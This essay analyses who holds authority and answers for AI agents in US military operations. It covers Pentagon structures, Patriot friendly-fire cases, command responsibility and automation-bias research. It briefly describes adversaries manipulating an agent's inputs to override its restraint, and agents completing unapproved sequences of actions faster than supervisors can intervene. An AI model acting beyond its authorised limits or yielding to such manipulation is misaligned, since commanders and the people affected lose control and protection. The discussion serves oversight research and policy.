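# Who should hold authority over decisions that AI agents carry out in military operations

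## Command, delegation and AI agents in armed forces

Command is an officer's lawful authority over subordinates by virtue of rank or post. In most states it begins with a civilian leader and passes down through generals and admirals to the people who crew ships, run networks and fire weapons. At every step, someone is entitled to give the order and someone answers for it. Armed forces are now using AI agents within this chain of command. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can use tools or equipment to act, not only to advise. Some agents finish an action before anyone has time to review it, so a force that uses them has to decide who sets their limits, who may deploy them, and who answers for what they do.

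The United States has published more about these decisions, and reorganised more in 2026, than other countries have. Its armed forces belong to the Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025.

### What a commander can hand down

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 162*, the President's orders normally pass through the Secretary of Defense to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters such as US Central Command that directs forces from several services in operations. Combatant commanders set the chain of command below that level. They may organise and employ their forces as they think necessary, control equipment and training, suspend subordinates, and assign command functions to the commanders under them.

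Soldiers have a maxim that you can delegate authority but not responsibility. A combatant commander who gives a mission to a subordinate still answers to the President and the Secretary for how it turns out, while the subordinate answers to the commander. Authority here means the recognised right to decide that an action will happen, which is different from the ability to carry it out. A person can have either one without the other, as when a sergeant at a launch console is able to fire but has no right to.

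No commander can approve every shot in person, so armed forces use rules of engagement, which are orders from higher command that set when, where, against whom and with what weapons a unit may use force. These rules give permission before anyone knows the exact circumstances. In air defence, for example, a missile battery under "weapons hold" may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at aircraft that its crew has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything the crew has not identified as friendly. A senior commander can radio the crew to widen or narrow its freedom to fire.

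Because such rules pair a condition with a permission, they might be given to machines as well as people. This would be delegated autonomy, in which someone entitled to do so gives a machine freedom, in advance and within stated limits, to act without case-by-case approval. Joey Gagnard, a defence columnist, thinks this is a natural step. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, he divides command into authority, responsibility and decision-making, and argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. The commander might only tell the machine to look for the enemy inside a defined area or, in a high-intensity war with no civilians present, to find and destroy targets there. In both cases, Gagnard holds that the commander remains responsible for the whole mission.

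The comparison gets weaker where rules of engagement depend on the judgment of the person reading them. A gun crew under "weapons free" may still notice that the aircraft in its sights is an airliner off course. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, sees the lack of such judgment as the main danger of military agents. Its paper *Lost in Definition* warns that a system could carry out a task perfectly but miss a change in the local situation that had made the task a catastrophic mistake. An agent also cannot be held to account. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable for it but an agent does not, so the commander has to own every authority and every risk. CSIS would spread responsibility more widely, among the commander who used the system, the designers who decided which databases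 it can reach, and the institutions that set up its oversight.

### Who can order what in the Pentagon

For decades Americans disagreed about whether the services or the joint commands ran operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) traces the present arrangement to failures in the early 1980s, including the attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut. Some observers blamed confusion over who was ultimately in charge. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which separated the people who fight from the people who raise and equip the force.

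Combatant commanders, who run military operations, can order the forces assigned to them to do almost anything lawful that the mission requires, presumably including switching an AI agent on or off. They have much less say over what kind of agent they get. Combatant commands can state what they need, and those needs can drive what the Pentagon buys, but the services manage most acquisition programmes and write the budgets. Even the money for operations typically reaches a combatant command through the services. Congress has given two of the commands, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, unique legal authorities.

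The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, grouped under three military departments) recruit, train and equip forces. A service secretary has authority over forces that are not assigned to a combatant command. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 165. Combatant commands*, the secretary also continues to administer and support the forces that are assigned to one, subject to the combatant commander's authority. So the Secretary of the Army can decide which software soldiers train with and carry, but cannot tell them what to do with it once they are assigned to the commander in the Pacific.

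The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff outranks every other member of the U.S. armed forces but "may not exercise military command" over any of them under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 152*. The Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, has "no executive authority" under *Title 10—Armed Forces § 155*. Congress wanted the services to work together but feared a general staff strong enough to threaten civilian control. The Chairman can pass on orders from the President or the Secretary, advise both, and develop joint doctrine, the official written principles by which forces from different services plan and fight together.

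That leaves the Secretary's own staff, which handles purchasing, testing and policy. Two parts of it matter most for agents. One is the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, where Secretary Pete Hegseth set up what he called a "barrier removal SWAT team". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the team may waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless it is set by statute, and may take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth said the places where barriers arise include testing and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. The team can therefore remove a check that a commander may have been relying on, even though it commands no troops.

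The other is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) directed the office to supply the common foundations for seven flagship AI projects. Its influence depends on cooperation. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, the office's second in command, said in October that the office could not make the department's data usable on its own, and pointed to an "expectation from the top" that everyone would share data. The office is not part of the operational chain that Congress wrote into section 162. It can shape what a commander's software can do, but to get a combatant commander to stop using an agent, it has to persuade the commander or get the Secretary to issue the order.

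All these lines of authority meet only at the Secretary of Defense, who answers to the President. If a combatant commander wants an agent to operate freely and a staff office wants tighter control, there is therefore no obvious official below the top of the department to settle the dispute. Congress may change this arrangement, as a Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

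### What an agent adds to older automation

Until recently, most military AI did one narrow task, such as labelling tanks in photographs, and left a person to decide what the tanks meant. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, Gagnard compares the shift to agents to the difference between a system that forecasts a storm and one that moves the fleet to harbour before the rain starts. An agent is a model, usually a large language model, inside software that gives it tools, a memory and a planning loop. Someone gives the agent a goal, and it breaks the goal into tasks, carries one out, checks the result and picks the next.

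AI agents are awkward for a chain of command because they choose their steps as they work toward a goal. An officer who approves the goal has not approved the steps, because they have not been written yet. Steps that look harmless individually can also add up to something the officer would have refused.

Past performance is also a poor guide to what an agent can do, because an agent that succeeds at hard tasks may still fail at easy ones. War on the Rocks cites test results in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. By contrast, armed forces trust a captain with a company partly because captains have passed through the same schools and posts, and somebody who can do the hard parts of the job can nearly always do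 the easy ones.

CSIS compared how leading technology firms and consultancies define an AI agent. The definitions agreed only that an agent has some degree of autonomy, and they differed on what autonomy meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to include them. CSIS prefers to classify each system by its role in a decision, what it may start by itself, and what needs a person's approval. This is more useful to a commander than any definition, because two products called agents can differ on those points.

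Military writers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless a person stops it. Having a human on the loop protects people only if that person can see what is happening and has time to step in. Neither may be possible when an agent works in seconds.

The same headquarters can want both close human supervision of AI agents and agents that need little of it. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described a growing number of agents in October. His staff monitor the agents daily, retrain them where needed and decide task by task what they may do alone. Eubank said that, for now, a human is in the loop for all of it. Yet Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*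 (2026) reports that the command has sought cyber agents that "must operate with minimal human oversight", though nobody has confirmed that a working tool exists.

### What the Pentagon has fielded

The AI agents that most American service members encounter are office software. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives staff access to commercial AI models and lets them build their own agents. The Department of War (2026) counted more than 1.6 million users in total by late June 2026. On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported more than two million users in a single week, a large share of a department of roughly three million people.

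The number of agents built so far seems uncertain. The Pentagon wrote of hundreds of thousands in the first six months, while Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quoted the Chief Digital and AI Officer's figure of more than 100,000 custom agents. The two may be counting different things. Many of these agents do routine but useful work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one that an Army captain's team built in a tent at Fort Campbell, alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, which cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Such projects also mean that small teams far from any policy office are deciding what agents can access and do. A Pentagon intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* was enthusiastic about letting people build their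 own agents, but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

Agent Network is much closer to combat. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 under the Chief Digital and AI Office, in partnership with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its contractors include Palantir, whose software already underpins the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, and a smaller firm called Lumbra. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. MeriTalk reports that the first uses include predictive targeting, and that the Pentagon wants one common network so that units don't each have to build their own tools.

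*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Department of War's press release for the launch, says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. But selecting and striking targets are the last two steps in a long sequence. Before a commander chooses anything, the agents have already sorted the reports and put together the options, and a commander with only seconds to decide is unlikely to look for a missing one. CSIS describes how this could go wrong even if no machine fires a shot. A headquarters might install a planning assistant, then find that its officers argue less about the plan and can no longer tell whether they or the software are responsible for a bad one. The project's remit may also be wider than the press release suggests. Help Net Security describes the agents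 in the January strategy as covering everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

Three weeks before the launch, on 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster, requires that no supplier be able to disable a system that troops depend on, and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which excludes machines.

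An AI agent still needs a place in the chain of command. With a human subordinate, the same commander usually sets the limits, gives the go-ahead, calls the subordinate back and demands a report afterwards. With an agent, these jobs may be split among several people and organizations. A staff office in Washington and its contractors may decide what the software can access or change, a commander in Hawaii may decide to use it, whoever runs the network may control the off switch, and the logs may be on a server that none of them controls. Illia Pashkov, a software founder whom Defense One interviewed, worries most about a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". Assigning authority over an agent therefore means deciding who sets the limits on what it may do, who grants it the freedom to act within them, who can withdraw that freedom quickly enough to matter,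 and who keeps the record of what it did and on whose authority.

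## When a machine's action counts as authorised

Discussions of military AI often confuse authority with capability, control or permission. An admiral in Hawaii may have authority over an air strike without knowing how to fly, and a missile battery is still capable of firing after headquarters has forbidden it to. Control is the power to steer or stop a system while it runs. A contractor who can shut down a server controls every agent on it but has no right to decide whether an operation goes ahead. In software, permission is a setting that allows an action. An administrator who ticks the wrong box may give an agent permission to cancel a fuel shipment that no supply officer agreed to cancel.

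An AI agent can have the capability and permission to take an action, with a person nominally in control, without anyone having decided that it should.

### The authority gap

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, thinks fast machines make this happen routinely. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he describes an authority gap between what a commander is entitled to decide and what a fielded system does before anyone can intervene. American policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli objects that it supplies no mechanism to make the judgment come before the action. His argument has three premises.

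One premise is that if a system acts by default while a person watches, and it finishes an action before that person could have refused, it has in practice acted without authority. The commander then bears the consequences of a decision they never made, and an enemy who knows that the supervisors are slower than the machine can plan to exploit this.

Steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful sequence, so checking them one at a time will miss the harm.

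The remaining premise is that an adversary who can shape what a model reads can often talk it out of its own restraint.

Oktenli concludes that the check on an agent's authority should be outside the model. A system about to take a serious action should pause, and abort if no authorisation arrives in time. It should also have less freedom when the stakes are higher. An agent might reposition itself or gather more sensor data on its own, but a strike that could do irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval.

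The premises about sequences and persuasion seem right, and they would apply to a slow agent as well as a fast one. The argument relies on the premise about time to get from a lack of supervision to a lack of authority, but as Oktenli words it, that premise would also count some authorised actions as unauthorised.

### Permission given in advance

A sentry can return fire before a senior officer has a chance to refuse and still act with authority, because the rules of engagement already cover the case. A machine's action can be authorised in advance in a similar way. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, writes in *Patriot Wars* that shooting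 down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly.

A commander who switches a Patriot air defence system to automatic because ballistic missiles may be coming has decided in advance on a whole class of actions, which is standing delegation. Authorisation probably doesn't require that someone be able to refuse each action as it happens. If it did, a successful interception in automatic mode could be unauthorised even when the commander wanted exactly that result, which is hard to believe.

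Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same shift in a table of five levels of autonomy. At the lower levels, a person decides on the spot. At the fourth, the system chooses and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people exercise authority earlier, through design and prior authorisation. Annett and Giordano count this as meaningful involvement, but warn that it removes human deliberation at the moment of action.

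Oktenli's premise holds in a narrower form. An action that nobody had time to refuse is authorised only if it belongs to a class of actions approved beforehand by someone entitled to approve it. This version also helps to interpret NSPM-11, the June presidential memorandum. According to War on the Rocks, the memorandum's update to Directive 3000.09 is meant to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". A machine that acts too fast to supervise can do that only by taking kinds of action that someone in the chain has already approved.

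The delegation then depends on how well someone has described the class. "Shoot down enemy missiles" is clear to a general, but a computer needs speeds, angles and radar returns. The delegation is sound only as far as the class the machine can detect matches the one the commander has in mind.

How far they match depends on what else is in the sky. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard had few other objects to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war its users would have tolerated a great deal of risk. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where friendly aircraft also fly, so the same logic was a poor guide for it. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

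### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These were two of the 11 engagements Hawley counted, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. MIT Technology Review quotes the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, as calling the operating protocol "largely automatic". SpaceNews reports that the panel thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. However, the two shootdowns went wrong in different ways, and neither is a clear example of the authority gap.

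In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet's track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and Patriot's computer classified it as one heading straight for the battery. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but it had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules.

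On any ordinary reading, then, the crew had authority to fire. The problem was the class of targets their superiors had approved. Patriot's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the RAF board called them "very broad". It thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The approved class included a British jet on its way home, although nobody who approved it had intended that.

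The crew's main problem was that they had no reason to doubt the screen, not that they were short of time. The board found that they had about one minute to decide, and that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. This left them with few sources of information besides the system itself, which their training had taught them to trust and to act on quickly. *Who Holds the Reins?*, a commentary on AI in warfare from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, warns that oversight may be illusory when people rely on the same inputs as the machine.

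The second shooting came after commanders had tried to prevent a repeat. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which was meant to give them a second look because nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead.

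In this case a tighter description of ballistic missiles might not have helped much. The director gave permission without deciding to release a weapon, because he either did not know or did not remember that his order would do so. A standing delegation therefore also requires that the person who activates it understands what it will do, which is a hard condition to meet for an AI agent whose settings may run to many pages.

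The Air Force, which directs Patriot units in operations, then took away their right to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Requiring approval for each action avoids badly drawn classes, but it can leave a force unable to defend itself.

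### A munition that has lost its link

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander sends one to destroy mobile radars inside a marked area during the next 40 minutes, while an operator watches its video feed and can call off the strike. After ten minutes, the enemy jams the operator's link to the munition. After 25 minutes, the munition finds a radar parked beside a clinic. No one can stop the strike, and it is unclear whether anyone has authorised it.

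Whether the strike was authorised depends on what the commander decided about jamming. If the commander foresaw it, studied the area and accepted that the munition would search for targets unsupervised until minute 40, the strike was authorised, though the commander may have been reckless to approve it. If the commander agreed to the mission only because an operator would be watching, the approval ended when jamming cut the link. The munition will still carry on unless someone has programmed in a rule for losing the link.

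In a difficult and probably common case, the commander never considered the question and the munition follows a factory setting, so nobody with authority has decided anything. The sensible rule is to treat the commander's silence as a refusal. This is close to Oktenli's call for systems that stop if authorisation is missing.

This has a drawback when communications are jammed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, describes jamming as the strongest military case for autonomy, because a weapon that needs its operator becomes useless once the enemy cuts the link. The group adds that the danger of an unintended attack is also greatest then, because no one can recall the weapon. A commander can partly resolve this dilemma by deciding beforehand what the weapon may do if the link fails. For example, a munition could be allowed five more minutes over open desert but none over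 a town. The shorter the time and the emptier the area, the easier it is to believe that the commander's assessment of the situation is still accurate when the munition dives.

### How much one person can review

Loitering munitions make few decisions that matter, but Oktenli imagines agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute, too many for people to check.

As an illustration, if an agent makes 200 decisions a minute and a reviewer needs five seconds for each, one reviewer can check 12 a minute, or 6 per cent of them. Reviewing every decision would require 17 people (200 divided by 12 is 16.7), assuming that none of them ever pauses. Cover around the clock in eight-hour shifts would require 51 people for a single agent.

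| Seconds per review | Decisions one person reviews per minute | Share of 200 | People for full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 6% | 17 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 4.3% | 24 |

Extra reviewers help only if the decisions are independent, and an agent usually needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. If it has to wait five seconds for each of 200 decisions, it waits almost 17 minutes in total, however many people are on duty. A large team also does not help catch harmful sequences of steps, because when each decision goes to whoever is free, a reviewer sees roughly one step in 17 and may not know what the steps are leading to.

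The solution is to have a person review only the serious decisions. If there are 200 decisions a minute and one in 20 is serious, one person can just about review those ten. But somebody has to write the rule that selects them, and a commander who accepts the rule has delegated the other 190. The rule may also shape the serious decisions. Annett and Giordano write that AI systems in intelligence work have already narrowed the options that people perceive before any human review begins.

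### A five-second rule

In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require by law at least five seconds for human review and a decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. The law would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

The group bases its five-second minimum on research into how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Below about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening. Their understanding improves considerably until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. The group admits that five seconds is far from ideal. It also seems to conflict with the same paper's claim that with ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic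 and manual operation becomes meaningless because the operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it.

The proposal covers lethal engagements but not an agent's smaller decisions, so 200 a minute would be the wrong figure for calculating review time. But if 30 loitering munitions under one operator find targets at the same moment, 30 five-second windows open together, and the operator can examine only one target before they all close. The other 29 engagements will have had the required five seconds without any scrutiny.

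If each munition must instead wait for the operator's approval, approving them all takes two and a half minutes, and some of the targets will have moved by then. The paper seems to favour waiting, since it says the rule would make human approval the norm. But it also describes the window as time to intervene when the machine is wrong, which sounds more like a veto. Whether the munitions strike if the operator doesn't respond probably matters more than the length of the window.

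The exclusion for defensive systems is understandable after what happened to Patriot when the Air Force insisted on approving every shot. But it would presumably cover Patriot itself, and the 2003 shootings are among the paper's main evidence that human supervision fails. According to the paper, the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The RAF board put the time to decide at about a minute, which is 12 times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired. The group accepts that time is not enough by itself, and that operators also need training, a display that shows why the machine recommends something, and commanders who expect them to question it.

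The waivers may be the most useful part. By signing one, a commander decides that a machine may kill on a particular mission without waiting for a person's approval, and Congress learns of the decision. The waiver is a standing delegation from a named commander. Waivers would be much less useful if commanders signed them routinely, which could easily happen in a war with widespread jamming.

### Whether people who approve exercise judgment

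Guaranteed time helps only if people use it to think. Hawley is sceptical, and writes that officials have treated the requirement for "positive human control" of air defences as met when little more than a person's presence at the console has been ensured. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites *Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air defence by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, for the similar conclusion that operators have, over decades, come to merely approve what the machine proposes.

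People show automation bias when they rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features the researchers had partly or wholly hidden.

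After most answers, participants received a second opinion and could change their minds. The researchers varied at random whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a middling background and dropped to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had got every practice picture right also switched less often after AI advice, 18 per cent of the time compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got them all wrong.

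These figures include cases where people were right to give way, because half of the advice was correct. The participants were also members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, dealt with both problems by repeating the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

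The cadets responded to advice roughly as a commander would want. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer by eye, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When only the trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, and after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

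The results for algorithm aversion look worse, but they may exaggerate the distrust. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, close to the expected total of about 524 trials with AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of every nine conditions. The count therefore appears to include trials in which the cadet and the algorithm already agreed, where keeping an answer does not mean rejecting advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

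The experiment cannot establish that West Point's training caused the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. The cadets were volunteers from one course, they took the test three years after the public did, and no one's life depended on their answers. They also committed to an identification before they saw the machine's, whereas the Patriot crew started from the machine's classification, as the user of an agent often will.

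The researchers could not test for errors of omission either, where people fail to act because the system has raised no alarm. That seems the more likely mistake for someone on the loop, who may watch an agent behave well for weeks. An Army general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 shootings described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More reliable machines may make the job harder, since a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

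People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

One response is to let the machine decide only when it is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in an online experiment where people checked facts with help from AI. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and passed the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

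For a commander, that would be a standing delegation limited by the machine's confidence. It may work well for fact-checking, but it might not have saved the Tornado, which met every criterion in Patriot's computer. Someone also has to set the limit. In a later op-ed, Oktenli argues that the people who build a machine decide in advance who holds authority when they choose how to show its confidence to the user. A programmer who lowers a threshold from 95 to 90 per cent changes what the commander has authorised, perhaps without either of them realising it.

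## Who answers for what a machine does

If a programmer changes what a commander has authorised without either of them noticing, and people are killed as a result, someone still has to answer for it. A person is answerable for an action if they must account for it to someone who can impose consequences, such as a superior, a court or a legislature. Armed forces settle who has authority before they act, but often work out who is answerable only afterwards.

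The person with authority over a decision is not always the person who answers for it. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors, while its captain was asleep in his cabin. The Navy relieved him of command, because a captain answers for the ship whoever has the watch, but it later dropped the criminal charges against him. By contrast, an official in Washington who waives a safety test may never have to explain the results to anyone. Armed forces try to make those who hold authority answer for how they use it, partly because people take more care over decisions they expect to answer for.

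### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that for certain machines there may be nobody to answer at all. Andreas Matthias made the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and it has two premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience cannot predict it that well, even in principle.

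It follows that nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using them or accept this gap in responsibility.

Robert Sparrow applied this question to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. He assumes that people may fight a war only if they can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause, and then considers who that could be. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and they do not control the choices it makes for itself. The commander did not pick the target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it seems to blame the person who sent it. The aircraft did pick the target, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concludes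 that using such a weapon would be wrong.

Matthias's first premise seems too strong. The owner of a dog that has already bitten two people cannot predict whom it will bite next, but is plainly to blame for letting it loose in a playground. Foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough for blame. A commander who sends an agent to find targets in a town can foresee that it may mistake a house for a barracks, even without knowing which house. The second premise also needs adjusting, since many of today's agents run on models that do not learn in the field. These agents are still hard to predict because they choose their own steps.

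A smaller gap in responsibility remains. Sometimes everyone will have taken reasonable care and the machine will still do something nobody had reason to expect. Such accidents already happen in war, but one caused by a machine can look like a crime. A soldier who shoots prisoners can be tried for murder, but if an agent in a carefully tested weapon shoots them, there may be no one who intended it or was careless.

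### What a commander should have known

Under the long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had committed atrocities in the Philippines.

The modern test is in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Military commanders are guilty if they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that forces under their effective control were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The United States has not joined the court, and American military judges have sometimes required more. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had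 massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the panel that it could hold Medina responsible for his men's crimes only if he had actually known what they were doing, and the panel acquitted him.

The "should have known" standard is a fairly good reply to Matthias, because it stops commanders from escaping blame by not asking. A commander should presumably know an agent's test results, its record on similar missions and any faults operators have reported.

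But the doctrine makes commanders liable for other people's crimes, and a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind, which an agent is not generally thought to have. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to show that the commander personally did wrong, for example by launching an attack recklessly or neglecting a duty. Liability under the doctrine also depends on what the commander could have known. If nobody tested an agent, the commander could have known little about it beyond the lack of testing. An office that waives a test can therefore leave the commander less informed and harder to blame.

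In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a "tracing" condition that would address responsibility before anyone uses the system. Any outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understood what it could do, and recognised that others could rightly hold them to account for what it did. A general who signs for software without understanding it does not meet the condition, nor does an engineer who understands the software but thinks its use in war is someone else's responsibility. A force could apply this test before fielding an agent by naming the person and examining them on, for example, what the agent does when its data are ten years old.

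Holding a named person responsible for an automated system risks blaming someone who could barely control it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's cases the human takes the blame and the technology is protected. One example in her 2019 paper is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its confused pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

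The battalion officer whose order unintentionally fired a Patriot in 2003 would be an obvious candidate for the same treatment. A rule that "the commander is responsible" could put many more officers in his position. The doctrine of command responsibility offers them some protection because it requires effective control, which a commander with one second to stop a machine hardly has.

### Agents as subordinates

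Cody Nichols, who has commanded airmen and led cyber missions, agrees that agents cannot answer for anything but wants commanders to treat them as subordinates. In War on the Rocks, he proposes that the Pentagon organise agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions, run them on models that units control, and "let humans own the risk". He has tried this at home with dozens of agents that search for underpriced AI hardware and keep working when he is out of reach. Nichols argues that an agent can be a tool and still be treated as a subordinate, because the Army calls its mine-detector dogs a tool yet gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

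Commanders can manage AI agents in many of the ways they manage human subordinates. A commander can give an agent a mission and limits, try it on easy work first, demand reports, widen its freedom as its record improves, and take it off the job. Nichols's advice to qualify agents task by task makes sense because their abilities are so uneven.

Most of the reasons for punishing a soldier do not apply to an AI agent. An army punishes a soldier to deter others, to stop the soldier from repeating the offense, and because the soldier deserves it. Retraining or deleting an agent can stop it from repeating a mistake, and a fix can reach every copy at once. But the agent has no pay, rank or liberty to lose, so any deterrence has to be aimed at people.

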